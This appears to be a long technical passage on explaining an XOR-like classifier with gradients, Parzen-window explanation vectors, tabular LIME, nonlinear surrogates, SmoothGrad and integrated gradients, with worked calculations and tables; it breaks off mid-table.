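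However, a smooth score of finite complexity is enough to reproduce the decisions alone. Kumar constructs one that equals 1 throughout a box and drops below 1 outside it, so thresholding it at exactly 1 recovers the box. Kumar concludes that scores can differ greatly even when classification accuracy is near-perfect.

The gradient of this score is zero everywhere in the box, including on its edge. The rule that scores with the same decisions have the same gradient direction on the boundary holds only for scores whose gradient is nonzero there, so this score is an exception.

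XOR is also a small decision tree. Its positive class in the running example consists of two unbounded boxes, the quadrant where both features are positive and the one where both are negative. If one replaces each question by a logistic curve, multiplies the curves within each quadrant, adds the two quadrants and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1, the outcome is

tanh(βx1) · tanh(βx2).

This function has the same sign as tanh(βx1·x2) everywhere, so it is another smooth version of the same decision. On the axes, the two gradients point in the same direction, except at the origin, where both are zero. But at (0.1, 1) with β = 10, the new gradient is (4.2, 6×10⁻⁸) instead of (4.2, 0.42). The weight of x2 is smaller by a factor of almost seven million because x2 = 1 now lies on the flat part of its own curve.

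In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report them with their results. For the gradient of a smoothed decision, researchers should report the score, how it was smoothed and the value of β.

### Using the direction of the boundary

The gradient's direction on the boundary depends little on the choice of score, so one could try to base the explanation on it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) describes the gradient at an input as perpendicular to the decision boundary at that input, which is exact only if the input lies on the boundary. Elsewhere, the gradient is perpendicular to the contour through the input, the set of points with the same score. At (1, 1), the contour of the product is the curve x1·x2 = 1, and the gradient points diagonally, although the nearest parts of the boundary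 are vertical and horizontal.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, bound the difference between the gradient at a point and the gradient at the nearest boundary point. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the difference is at most λ times the distance between the two points. For the product, λ is 1 and the difference equals the bound. For example, the score's gradient is (1, 0.1) at (0.1, 1) and (1, 0) at the nearest boundary point, (0, 1), so the difference and the distance are both 0.1.

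The bound is of little use for many neural networks, because their gradients change abruptly from one linear region to the next. In such a network, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary that the region's linear function would have if it applied everywhere. The actual boundary may run in a quite different direction or lie in another region. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta propose computing the gradient at the nearest boundary point instead. Finding this point exactly is intractable for large networks, so they approximate it by searching for small changes to an image that alter its predicted class. On ImageNet photographs, the gradient at the image and the gradient at the boundary differed by 8.48 for an ordinary network, and by between 0.41 and 2.25 for networks trained to withstand small perturbations.

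For XOR, a boundary-based explanation is stable but omits one of the two features on which the rule depends. From (0.9, 1), the nearest boundary point is (0, 1), so only x1 gets a weight. From (1, 0.9), it is (1, 0), so only x2 does. At (1, 1), these two boundary points are equally near. The method shows which change would flip the decision most easily, and its result is almost independent of the score.

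### Raw score or probability?

With two classes, a classifier's probability for the positive class is often σ(2βg), which is tanh(βg) rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its gradient is half that of the smoothed decision, so at a single input, the gradients of the raw score and the probability give the features the same signs and ranking.

Smoothing changes how the weights compare between inputs. The raw score x1·x2 gives x1 a weight of 1 at both (0.1, 1) and (1, 1), but after smoothing with β = 10, the weight at (0.1, 1) is about fifty million times the weight at (1, 1). If features are ranked by averaging gradients over a dataset, inputs near the boundary will dominate the ranking when the gradients come from a steep probability curve, but not when they come from the raw score.

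The usual argument for using the raw score is that it avoids saturation. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs from which some types of data are missing, measures the importance of each piece of evidence with the gradient of the predicted class's raw score. The paper rejects the logarithm of the probability as an alternative because its gradient also becomes very small when the model is confident. Saturation also discards information about distance from the boundary. According to *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), once the probability is above about 0.99, two inputs have practically indistinguishable probabilities even if one is ten times as far from the boundary as the other.

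With several classes, a raw score can mislead in a different way. A typical network computes one raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which divides each class's exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out that adding the same function of the input to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the gradient of each score arbitrarily. Suppose that class A has the raw score 3·x1 + x2 and class B has 3·x1 − x2. The gradient of A's score makes x1 look three times as important as x2, but x1 has no effect on the probabilities because it raises both scores equally. With two classes, using the difference between the raw scores, here 2·x2, avoids this problem.

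The gradient of a probability contains such differences automatically. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives a formula for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to produce heatmaps of the important regions in an image. If E is the heatmap from a class's raw score and p is the class's probability, the heatmap from the probability of class c is

p_c · Σ p_k · (E_c − E_k),

where the sum runs over all other classes k. Subtracting E_k removes regions that count equally for a competing class. The factors p_c and p_k cause the saturation, because at least one of them is close to zero in every term when the classifier is confident.

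Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but accept that raw scores may work better for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. For two-class problems like the running example, the difference between the raw scores avoids both difficulties at a single input, but it is still only one of many scores that would give the same decisions.

### Explaining a classifier that outputs only labels

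Baehrens and colleagues were the first to use gradients to explain individual classifications, and they already had to deal with hard decisions. They start from an ideal classifier that knows the true class probabilities and always chooses the most probable class. The *explanation vector* of an input is the gradient of the probability that the true class differs from the chosen one, so it points in the direction in which the input would leave its class fastest.

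Many classifiers provide no such probability. The support vector machine, a common type at the time, does compute a score, but with the usual bell-shaped kernels this score tends to zero far from the training data. On the far side of a cluster of positive examples, the score therefore falls as one moves away from both classes, and its gradient suggests that the negative class lies in that direction. To avoid relying on such scores, Baehrens and colleagues imitate the classifier using nothing but its labels. They label a set of points with the classifier, place a Gaussian bell curve k of width σ on each point, and estimate the probability of class c at an input x as

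p(c | x) = (sum of k(x − xi) over points with label c) / (sum of k(x − xi) over all points).

This is a *Parzen window* estimate. It is smooth, so it has a gradient everywhere. The chosen σ minimizes how often the estimate disagrees with the classifier's labels.

If we apply the method to the four corners of XOR, (±1, ±1), the estimated probability of the positive class minus that of the negative class is exactly tanh(x1/σ²)·tanh(x2/σ²). This is the smoothed decision tree from above with β = 1/σ², so reducing the width σ has the same effect as making the tanh steeper. At (1, 1), both features get a weight of about 8×10⁻⁸ when the width is 0.316 (β = 10) and 0.32 when it is 1 (β = 1).

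Baehrens and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the width on a support vector machine with two features, each between 0 and 1, and a curved boundary. The width that best reproduced the labels, 0.00069, gave explanation vectors that were nonzero on the class boundaries and zero inside the classes. With a width of 0.1, the vectors inside the classes also pointed towards the other class, which the researchers considered more useful. With a width of 1.0, the full range of the data, only two directions remained, and some of the vectors pointed the wrong way. The smoothed function that most faithfully imitates a hard classifier is therefore also flat inside the classes. A user who wants nonzero weights everywhere has to accept a less faithful imitation, and matching the labels cannot determine how much less faithful it should be.

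The imitation solves one problem from the previous pages. Two classifiers that agree on all labels get the same explanation, whatever their internal scores, provided that the labelled points and the width are the same. The explanation now depends on an arbitrary width instead of an arbitrary score. The user can choose and report the width, but may not know the score.

Researchers trained a support vector machine to distinguish handwritten twos from eights. A model imitating it disagreed with it on 2% of the test images. They then altered each image in equal steps along its explanation vector, without recomputing the vector. Many twos turned into eights as the vector added the missing strokes. Some eights never became twos, which shows that a direction that is correct for a small step need not lead to the other class. This was probably because those images lay deep inside the cluster of eights.

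The gradient is also zero at the centre of a cluster between two clusters of the other class. For this case, Baehrens and colleagues propose taking the eigenvector of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the probability of leaving the class curves upwards most strongly. It has no orientation, since a step either way has the same effect. At the origin of the running example, where the gradient is zero because two boundaries cross, the same method gives the two diagonals, so it correctly identifies a joint change of both features. It helps little at (1, 1) with β = 10, because the second derivatives are almost zero as well.

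### Mutagenic molecules

The largest application in the paper is the mutagenicity study, the source of the epoxide example in the first section. Baehrens and colleagues had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and trained on 2,000 of them. Their classifier was a Gaussian process, which outputs a probability, so they could differentiate it without fitting a second model to imitate the classifier. It ranked a random mutagenic compound above a random non-mutagenic one 84% of the time.

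They first ranked the 142 molecular substructures by their average gradient over the test compounds. The ranking matched much of what chemists already knew. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth, which occurred in very few compounds, came 81st. Five substructures known to counteract mutagenicity had a mean rank of 138.

Epoxide was one of the nine. Its average gradient was positive, but when the researchers plotted steroids and non-steroids separately, they found that the gradients for steroids were slightly negative. A statistical test of the difference between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.00, compared with 0.12 when they split off a random group of compounds instead. They found a similar but weaker contrast for the substructure aliphatic nitrosamine, and as far as they knew, the pharmaceutical literature had not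 reported it.

Baehrens and colleagues interpret the small gradients as evidence that epoxide is irrelevant to the mutagenicity of steroids. The formula for the smoothed decision suggests that saturation could also be the cause. If the classifier was already confident that the steroids were harmless, the gradients would be small for every substructure. A change of sign would normally rule this out, because smoothing multiplies the gradient by a positive number, which can't change its sign. But the probability from a Gaussian process depends on the model's uncertainty as well as its score, so its gradient has a second term, for the change in uncertainty, which could make a value close to zero either positive or negative. The best support for the researchers' interpretation is laboratory work from 1983 that found steroids to be immune to epoxide's effect.

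The comparison also does not identify which features interact with epoxide. Steroids share a backbone of four fused carbon rings and can differ from other compounds in many of the 142 counts at once. The gradients show that the effect of epoxide depends on the rest of the molecule, but finding which substructures are responsible would require comparing molecules that differ in only one substructure.

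## What does LIME report for an XOR-like classifier?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only a classifier's outputs, so it can explain the hard decision sign(x1·x2) without a tanh curve or a choice of β. For XOR, however, the result depends largely on LIME's own settings.

### How tabular LIME works

In tables of numbers, LIME by default does not use the features themselves. It replaces each one by a yes/no variable, which is 1 if the feature lies in the same range as in the explained input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed this default procedure, which has four steps:

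1. **Binning.** LIME divides each feature's range into bins that contain equal shares of the training data. The default is four bins, with the quartiles as boundaries.
2. **Sampling.** To create an altered input, LIME picks a bin at random for each feature separately and draws a value inside it from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. It does this 5,000 times by default and runs the classifier on every sample.
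3. **Weighting.** Each sample gets the weight exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of features whose bin differs from that of the explained input. The width ν controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. **Fitting.** LIME fits a weighted linear regression of the outputs on the yes/no variables and presents the coefficients as the explanation. The default, ridge regression, adds a penalty for large coefficients, but at ordinary widths the penalty has almost no effect.

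A coefficient of 0.3 for x1 means that the surrogate's output is 0.3 higher when x1 is in its current bin than when it is in any other bin. A gradient instead describes the effect of a small increase in x1.

The neighbourhood is also unusual because a sample's weight depends only on how many of its features fall in a different bin from the instance being explained. A value just across a bin boundary therefore counts as much as one at the far end of the range.

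### The coefficients in closed form

The samples are random, so the coefficients vary from run to run, but Garreau and von Luxburg prove that they settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. For d features, p bins per feature and a bounded output f, and without the ridge penalty, the coefficient of feature j tends to

β_j = c^(−d) · [ p²c²/(pc − 1) · E(π·z_j·f) − pc/(pc − 1) · E(π·f) ],

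where π is a sample's weight, z_j is the yes/no variable, E is the average over samples and c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p)·exp(−1/(2ν²)). After some algebra, this is the weighted average output of the samples that share the input's bin for feature j, minus the weighted average output of those that do not.

If ν is very large, every sample has a weight of 1 and the formula becomes

β_j = p/(p − 1) · ( E[f | x_j in the input's bin] − E[f] ).

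Apart from the constant p/(p − 1), this is the average output given the feature's bin, minus the overall average.

Garreau and von Luxburg also derive the coefficients for products of one-feature functions, f = f1(x1)·f2(x2)·…·fd(xd). One can rearrange their result as

β_j = (average of f_j in the input's bin − average of f_j in the other bins) × (product of the weighted averages of all the other factors).

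LIME multiplies the effect of x1 by the average of the factor that contains x2. In XOR, that factor is positive for half of the data and negative for the other half, so its average is close to zero.

### The calculation for XOR

In this example, the classifier is f = sign(x1)·sign(x2) and the data are symmetric around zero. Each feature has four bins, two negative and two positive. In the input being explained, x1 and x2 are both positive.

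The function sign(x1) is 1 in the input's own bin. Of the other three bins, one is positive and two are negative, so the average there is −1/3, and the difference is 4/3. For the average of sign(x2), let q = exp(−1/(2ν²)) be the weight of a sample with one differing bin. The input's own bin contributes 1, the other positive bin q and the negative bins −q each, which gives (1 − q)/(1 + 3q). The two features play the same role, so both have the coefficient

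β = (4/3) · (1 − q)/(1 + 3q).

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as ν² = 0.75d, which is 1.5 for two features. With this width, q is 0.72, the average of sign(x2) is 0.09, each coefficient is 0.12, and the intercept is −0.07. For the explained input, the surrogate predicts −0.07 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.17, whereas the classifier outputs 1. The surrogate explains about 0.6% of the weighted variance of the classifier's outputs.

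The LIME library's default width differs slightly from the paper's. Its documentation gives the width as 0.75·√d, and the weighting formula in a copy of its source file, *lime tabular*, makes this width equal to ν. So ν² is 0.5625d, or 1.125 for two features, which gives coefficients of 0.16, an intercept of −0.10, a prediction of 0.23 and an explained variance of 1.2%. For classifiers, the library explains the probability of a class, which here is 0 or 1 instead of −1 or 1. This halves the coefficients, so a user would see 0.08 for each feature.

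In the limit of a very wide neighbourhood, both coefficients are exactly 0, because in balanced XOR the average output is the same in every bin of x1.

The coefficients also shrink if the data contain irrelevant features, because the default width grows with d. With two relevant features and eight irrelevant ones, the formula gives the relevant features coefficients of 0.02 at the paper's width and 0.03 at the library's. A coefficient estimated from 5,000 samples has a random error of about 0.03, so one run could not reliably distinguish the relevant features from the irrelevant ones.

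Comparing explanations of several inputs helps, as it does with tangents. If x2 becomes negative while x1 stays in the same positive bin, both coefficients become −0.12, so the same bin of x1 now lowers the output instead of raising it.

### Small weights and the fidelity score

A small coefficient can mean that a feature is irrelevant or that its effect depends on another feature and cancels on average. The coefficients alone do not distinguish these cases, but the surrogate's fidelity usually does. If x1 and x2 are irrelevant, leaving them out does not reduce the surrogate's fidelity, whereas in XOR the surrogate captures almost none of the variation in the output.

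With every explanation, the library returns a fidelity score, R², which is the share of the weighted variance that the surrogate explains. The score is not in the list of features and weights that users normally plot. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy use in buildings, uses R² to check each LIME explanation. In that study, LIME did poorly on a neural network in which the relationship between building type and energy use was highly non-linear.

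R² needs a comparison value, because the bins also limit it. Suppose the classifier is sign(x1), with no interaction. At the paper's width, the coefficients are 4/3 and 0, which correctly identify the relevant feature, but R² is only 39%. This is because the surrogate treats the three other bins alike, although one of them has the same sign as the input's bin. So 39% is the highest R² the surrogate can reach for this simple rule, and 0.6% is far below it.

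R² is also uninformative when the output hardly varies, because there is almost nothing to explain. The size of the error distinguishes this case from XOR. With outputs on a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error is 0 for a constant classifier and about 1 for XOR.

Even a large error does not prove that features interact. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear function of ten features for an input near the centre of the data. LIME gave clearly nonzero coefficients with four bins per feature, but with five bins all of them were close to zero, because the input lay in the middle bin of every feature and the higher outputs on one side cancelled the lower outputs on the other. R² is also close to zero here, although a linear function has no interactions. A user who finds small weights and a poor fit should try another number of bins before concluding that features interact.

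### Changing the width

The table shows how the XOR explanation depends on ν, ignoring the ridge penalty.

| Width ν | Weight of a sample with one differing bin | Each coefficient | Surrogate's prediction | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 32% |
| 1.06 (library default) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.2% |
| 1.22 (paper's default) | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.6% |
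| very large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With a small width, samples in which both features have changed bins have almost no weight. The surrogate then describes what happens when one feature changes bins and the other does not, as the tangent does. This description is correct, but R² is relatively high only because the samples that would reveal the interaction hardly count, not because the surrogate has captured XOR. Kopper likewise warns in *LIME and Neighborhood* that a good fit at an extremely small width means little.

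At still smaller widths, the ridge penalty makes the coefficients tend to 0, as Garreau and von Luxburg report. The few samples that still have appreciable weight all lie in the input's own bins, so they don't show how the classifier's output changes outside those bins. Without the penalty, the coefficients would tend to 4/3.

A coefficient can change sign with the width. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this for a model trained on wine data, and one can reproduce it with XOR by making the data unbalanced. Suppose that x2 is negative in three of its four bins, and that the explained input again has two positive features. The weighted average of sign(x2) is now (1 − 3q)/(1 + 3q), which is positive if q is below 1/3 and negative above it. The coefficient of x1 therefore changes sign at a width of about 0.67.

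At the paper's default width, the coefficient for the present bin of x1 is −0.49, so LIME would report that this bin lowers the output. But the output is 1, its maximum, and making x1 negative would reduce it to −1. The coefficient is negative because most samples have negative x2, unlike the input being explained. The surrogate has an R² of 6% and assigns this input to the wrong class, predicting −0.24.

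Researchers disagree about how to choose the width. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large values because these keep the coefficients stable and are far from the widths at which the coefficients vanish or change erratically. They consider the default satisfactory. Kopper recommends the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable from run to run. In one of his examples, the output followed a wave-like curve and the true slope near the explained point was about −4.5. LIME found this slope with a width of 0.08, but with a width of 2 it returned an average slope of 0.64.

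For explaining one input, Kopper's advice suits XOR better, because a large width gives each feature's average effect, which is zero. But a small width needs more samples, especially with many features, and it does not show the interaction either.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Explaining the Explainer* that a poor choice of width can hide a feature even in a linear model. They used ordinary distance for the weights instead of counting bins. For the function 10·x1 − 10·x2 and a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features have equally strong effects. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 disappeared. LIME's default weights, which count bins, do not have this particular defect because they make the coefficients of a linear function independent of the width.

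### One explanation for a whole box

The bins divide the input space into rectangular boxes. The sampling and the weights don't depend on where the explained input lies within its box, so all inputs in a box get the same explanation, apart from random error. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this for a model trained on the wine data.

If the features in the running example follow a standard normal distribution, the boundary between the two positive bins is at about 0.67. The inputs (0.1, 1) and (0.6, 1) then fall in the same box and get the same LIME explanation. With β = 10, the gradient of the smoothed decision gives x1 a weight about 17,000 times as large at the first input as at the second. LIME is more stable here, but it does not show that the first input is much closer to the decision boundary. However, two almost identical inputs on opposite sides of a bin boundary can get quite different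 LIME explanations.

LIME does not reproduce the gradient's ranking of the features either. For the score x1·x2 and symmetric data, the product formula gives both features the same coefficient, which is 0.12 times the product of the average sampled values of x1 and x2 in their respective bins. But at (0.1, 1), the gradient of the score is (1, 0.1), which ranks x1 far above x2.

Counting bins can also produce a misleading weight for an AND-like rule. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a decision tree whose output was high only in a small "bump". For distant points whose first coordinate matched the bump's, LIME gave that coordinate a large weight, although the output around those points was flat.

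Suppose the output is 1 if both features are in their third bin and 0 otherwise. For an input in the third bin of x1 but the first bin of x2, changing x1 alone never affects the output. The formula for products still gives x1 a coefficient of 0.23 at the paper's width, compared with 0.32 for an input with both features in their third bin. The coefficient isn't zero because some samples change x2 to its third bin, where the bin of x1 does affect the output. It reflects an interaction, but a user would probably read it as an effect of x1 alone.

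### LIME and gradients as fits to different neighbourhoods

LIME and gradients use different neighbourhoods and losses in the scheme of Han and colleagues from the first section, which helps to explain why they disagree. The plain gradient matches slopes at a single point. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, matches slopes under Gaussian noise of a fixed width, and C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME, matches outputs under the same noise. LIME itself matches outputs when each feature either keeps its value or becomes zero, as when it removes words from a text.

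For the score x1·x2 at (1, 1), different neighbourhoods lead to very different weights:

| Neighbourhood of (1, 1) | Weights of x1 and x2 | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of vanishing width | 1 and 1 | approaches 100% |
| Each feature stays at 1 or becomes 0, all four combinations equally likely | 0.5 and 0.5 | 67% |
| Each feature stays at 1 or becomes −1, all four combinations equally likely | 0 and 0 | 0% |

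In the second row, the product is 1 if both features are kept and 0 otherwise, so it is equivalent to AND. The weights and explained variance match those Freedman found for AND. Setting features to zero never produces a negative score, so the samples don't show the reversal that makes the rule XOR-like. A high R² again indicates a good fit only in the neighbourhood where LIME computed it.

Han and colleagues do not regard the original LIME procedure as true function approximation, because a classifier takes numbers as inputs while LIME's surrogate takes yes/no variables. For a linear classifier, gradients return the weights, while the version of LIME that sets features to zero returns each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues also criticise implementations of LIME for not testing the surrogate on separate samples, which makes it possible to overfit when there are few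 samples.

Their experiments illustrate that no method is best in every neighbourhood. They trained neural networks on two datasets, one on life expectancy by country and one on home-equity loans, and then altered the features that each explanation ranked least important. If the ranking is right, the output should hardly change. LIME and related methods did best when they set these features to zero, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise instead. Methods therefore do better in an evaluation that alters the inputs in a way that resembles their own neighbourhood, so one has to know which changes matter before asking which explanation is better.

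### Surrogates that are not linear

A linear surrogate cannot represent the product, so an obvious remedy is to use a more flexible surrogate. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, includes QLIME, which fits a quadratic model. If that model contains the term x1·x2, it can reproduce the running example's score exactly.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, propose HF-LIME, which changes both the surrogate and the sampling. The surrogate is a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x1 − t), which are flat on one side of a point t and rise on the other, and of products of hinges. The score x1·x2 is exactly a combination of four such products:

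x1·x2 = [max(0, x1) − max(0, −x1)] · [max(0, x2) − max(0, −x2)].

If the user allows only single hinges, the surrogate is a sum of one-feature curves and has the same limitation as any additive model.

Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME on five datasets, using three types of classifier and six widths. On average, HF-LIME's typical error in the neighbourhood was 64.8% lower than LIME's. However, much of this gain comes from the sampling. LIME draws samples from the whole feature space and gives most of them little weight, while HF-LIME draws them from the neighbourhood. LEMON, an earlier method, also samples from the neighbourhood but uses a linear surrogate, and its error was 47% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, and this difference is a better estimate of what the non-linear surrogate contributes.

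The gain varied between classifiers. For a random forest trained on wine data, at LIME's default width, the errors were 0.376 for LIME, 0.124 for LEMON and 0.065 for HF-LIME. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, they were 0.985, 0.228 and 0.287 respectively, so LEMON, the linear surrogate with better sampling, did best. Shrestha and colleagues also note that the default width exceeds 1 for two or more features, and they do not consider such a neighbourhood truly local.

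In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use a decision tree in the form of a neural network as the surrogate. They found consistently higher fidelity than with the usual surrogates on several tabular datasets. *SymTorch* (2026) introduces SLIME, which fits a symbolic formula. On eight datasets, with five explained points in each, SLIME imitated neural networks much more closely than LIME did. On the six classification datasets, though, the researchers compared the probabilities only at the explained point. A surrogate can be accurate there and still miss an interaction, as the tangent at (1, 1) does.

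None of these comparisons tests specifically whether the surrogate finds an XOR-like interaction. HF-LIME, for example, could miss one because it builds its surrogate step by step, adding the terms that reduce the error most. With balanced XOR, a hinge in one feature barely reduces the error until the surrogate can multiply it by a hinge in the other, so the search could stop too early. A decision tree has the same problem, because its first split on balanced XOR brings no improvement.

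A surrogate that contains the product helps only if the explanation shows the product. HF-LIME sums the contributions of all terms that involve the same feature or the same combination of features. If the user sees only the single-feature totals, the explanation is again one number per feature.

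## Does averaging gradients, or following a path, recover the interaction?

A steep tanh is almost flat at (1, 1), so its gradient gives both features weights close to zero there. One remedy averages the gradient over many inputs scattered around (1, 1), some of which lie near the boundary. Another adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the explained input. A third method, Shapley values, uses no gradients. It switches the features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time and averages over the possible orders. All three can give x1 and x2 clearly nonzero weights at (1, 1), but each still returns one number per feature.

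### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of width σ added. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the method's developers wanted to deal with saturation and with derivatives that fluctuate sharply between neighbouring inputs.

For a smooth function, the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average. SmoothGrad therefore returns the exact gradient of a different function, the classifier's output averaged over the noise. For the hard decision sign(x1)·sign(x2), this average has a simple formula. The noise on the two features is independent, so each sign can be averaged separately, which gives

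erf(x1/(σ√2)) · erf(x2/(σ√2)),

where erf is the error function, another S-shaped curve from −1 to +1. The formula has the same structure as the smoothed decision tree from earlier, tanh(βx1)·tanh(βx2), with 1/σ in the role of β. The table gives its gradient at two inputs.

| Noise width σ | Weights at (1, 1) | Weights at (0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 0 and 0 | 4.8 and practically 0 |
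| 0.5 | 0.21 and 0.21 | 1.49 and 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.54 and 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.15 and 0.014 |

At (1, 1), noise of width σ = 0.1 almost never reaches the boundary, so the weights are practically zero. They peak at 0.36 when σ is about 0.8, then shrink as σ increases because very wide noise mixes all four quadrants.

There is no agreed way to choose the width. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) reports that SmoothGrad's inventors found a width of about 70% of the data's spread best for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 10–20% for ImageNet photographs. If we take the spread of the XOR corners to be 2, the distance from −1 to +1, the MNIST setting gives each feature a weight of 0.23 at (1, 1), while the ImageNet range gives weights from 0.00001 to 0.09.

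Averaging does not change the gradient of the raw score x1·x2. The gradient at a noisy copy of the input is (x2 + z2, x1 + z1), where the noise terms z1 and z2 average to zero. SmoothGrad therefore returns (x2, x1) at every noise width σ, which is (0, 0) at the origin. The result for the hard decision at the origin is also (0, 0) for every σ.

### The same weights from a linear fit

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, connected SmoothGrad with C-LIME, the continuous version of LIME that fits an unweighted linear function to the outputs at Gaussian samples. They proved that with unlimited samples both methods return

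Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a)),

where a is a noisy copy of the input and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. With equal and independent noise on every feature, the weight of x1 is just the covariance between x1 and the output, divided by σ². The proof applies Stein's lemma, which relates the average slope of a function under Gaussian noise to its covariance with the input, and then compares the result with the usual formula for least squares.

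Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it holds only for functions without jumps. For the hard decision, every gradient that SmoothGrad samples is zero, so the average is zero, while C-LIME correctly gives 0.33 at (1, 1) with σ = 1. Replacing the decision with a steep tanh restores the equality in theory, but most of the sampled gradients are then close to zero and a few near the boundary are very large. With β = 100, the gradients around (1, 1) have a standard deviation of about 6, so the average of 50 gradients has a random error of about 0.9, more than twice the true value. A linear fit to 50 outputs has an error of about 0.13.

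Agarwal and colleagues observed the reverse. They trained small, smooth networks on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping, and found that SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same explanations after about 100 samples, though SmoothGrad settled faster. Their bounds are consistent with both results. The number of samples required for SmoothGrad grows with the square of the largest gradient, whereas the bound for C-LIME only assumes outputs between −1 and 1.

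They also proved that the averaged explanation is stable. If no gradient is longer than G, moving the input by a small distance changes the explanation by at most G/(2σ) times that distance. For XOR, the effect of x1 therefore reverses gradually. With σ = 1, its weight in the averaged decision is 0.33 at (1, 1), 0.04 at (1, 0.1) and −0.04 at (1, −0.1), so x1 looks unimportant near the point where its effect changes sign.

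The connection with C-LIME also gives SmoothGrad a fidelity score, which it does not have on its own. At (1, 1) with σ = 1, the best linear function explains 28% of the variance of the hard decision under the noise, and no other σ gives a noticeably higher share. The weights are no longer close to zero, but the linear function they define misses most of the classifier's behaviour around the input.

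### Simple gradients or faithful ones?

SmoothGrad needs many samples for a precise average, but people usually use few to save computation. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SmoothDiff, which instead calculates expected derivatives at the non-linear units inside the network that cause the fluctuations, and is more than a hundred times faster. That would help with a steep tanh, where sampling is so unreliable, but the precise average at (1, 1) is still (0.33, 0.33), which doesn't show the interaction.

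In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) study how far smoothing moves an explanation away from the classifier. They treat SmoothGrad as a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes from a function and keeps slow ones. The filtered function is a surrogate that nobody explicitly chose. They define the *explanation gap* as the squared distance between the gradients of the classifier and the surrogate, summed over the data. Because the surrogate is usually inaccessible, they estimate the gap from the average spatial frequency of image classifiers' heatmaps, which is high when the heatmaps are grainy.

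For a network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the average frequency was 0.390 for plain gradients and 0.286 for SmoothGrad, an estimated gap of 0.104. A second network was trained with the same architecture but with a smooth activation function in place of the original, which has a sharp kink. Its plain gradients had an average frequency of only 0.202, and SmoothGrad lowered this by just 0.005. The smoother network thus had simpler gradients and almost no gap, but it is a different classifier. The effect of SmoothGrad also depended on the architecture. On ImageNet, the estimated gap was 0.017 for a standard convolutional network and 0.001 for a vision transformer.

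In the running example, the explanation gap does not measure whether the weights reveal the interaction. For the score x1·x2, the gap is zero at every width because smoothing does not change the gradient, but the weights (1, 1) do not show that the features interact. For tanh(10·x1·x2) at (1, 1), smoothing with σ = 1 moves the weights from almost zero to about 0.33 each. Under the definition, this change is a loss of faithfulness. Baehrens and colleagues met the same trade-off when they widened their Gaussian curves.

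### Following a path from a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced *integrated gradients* to deal with saturation. Their example is a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1 rather than 0. They therefore compare the input x with a baseline x′ and add up the gradient on the straight line between them:

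IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The attributions satisfy *completeness*, which means that they sum to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output between the baseline and the input.

For tanh(β·x1·x2) at (1, 1), we can work out the integral by hand. From the baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, α), and the derivative with respect to x1 is βα·sech²(βα²). Its integral from 0 to 1 is ½·tanh(β), and x2 gets the same amount. From (−1, −1), the path runs through (t, t) with t going from −1 to 1. The derivative βt·sech²(βt²) is negative on the first half of the path and positive on the second, and the two halves cancel exactly. From (−1, 1), only x1 changes, so x2 gets zero and x1 gets the entire change of 2·tanh(β). With a large β, tanh(β) is practically 1:

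| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Change to divide | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
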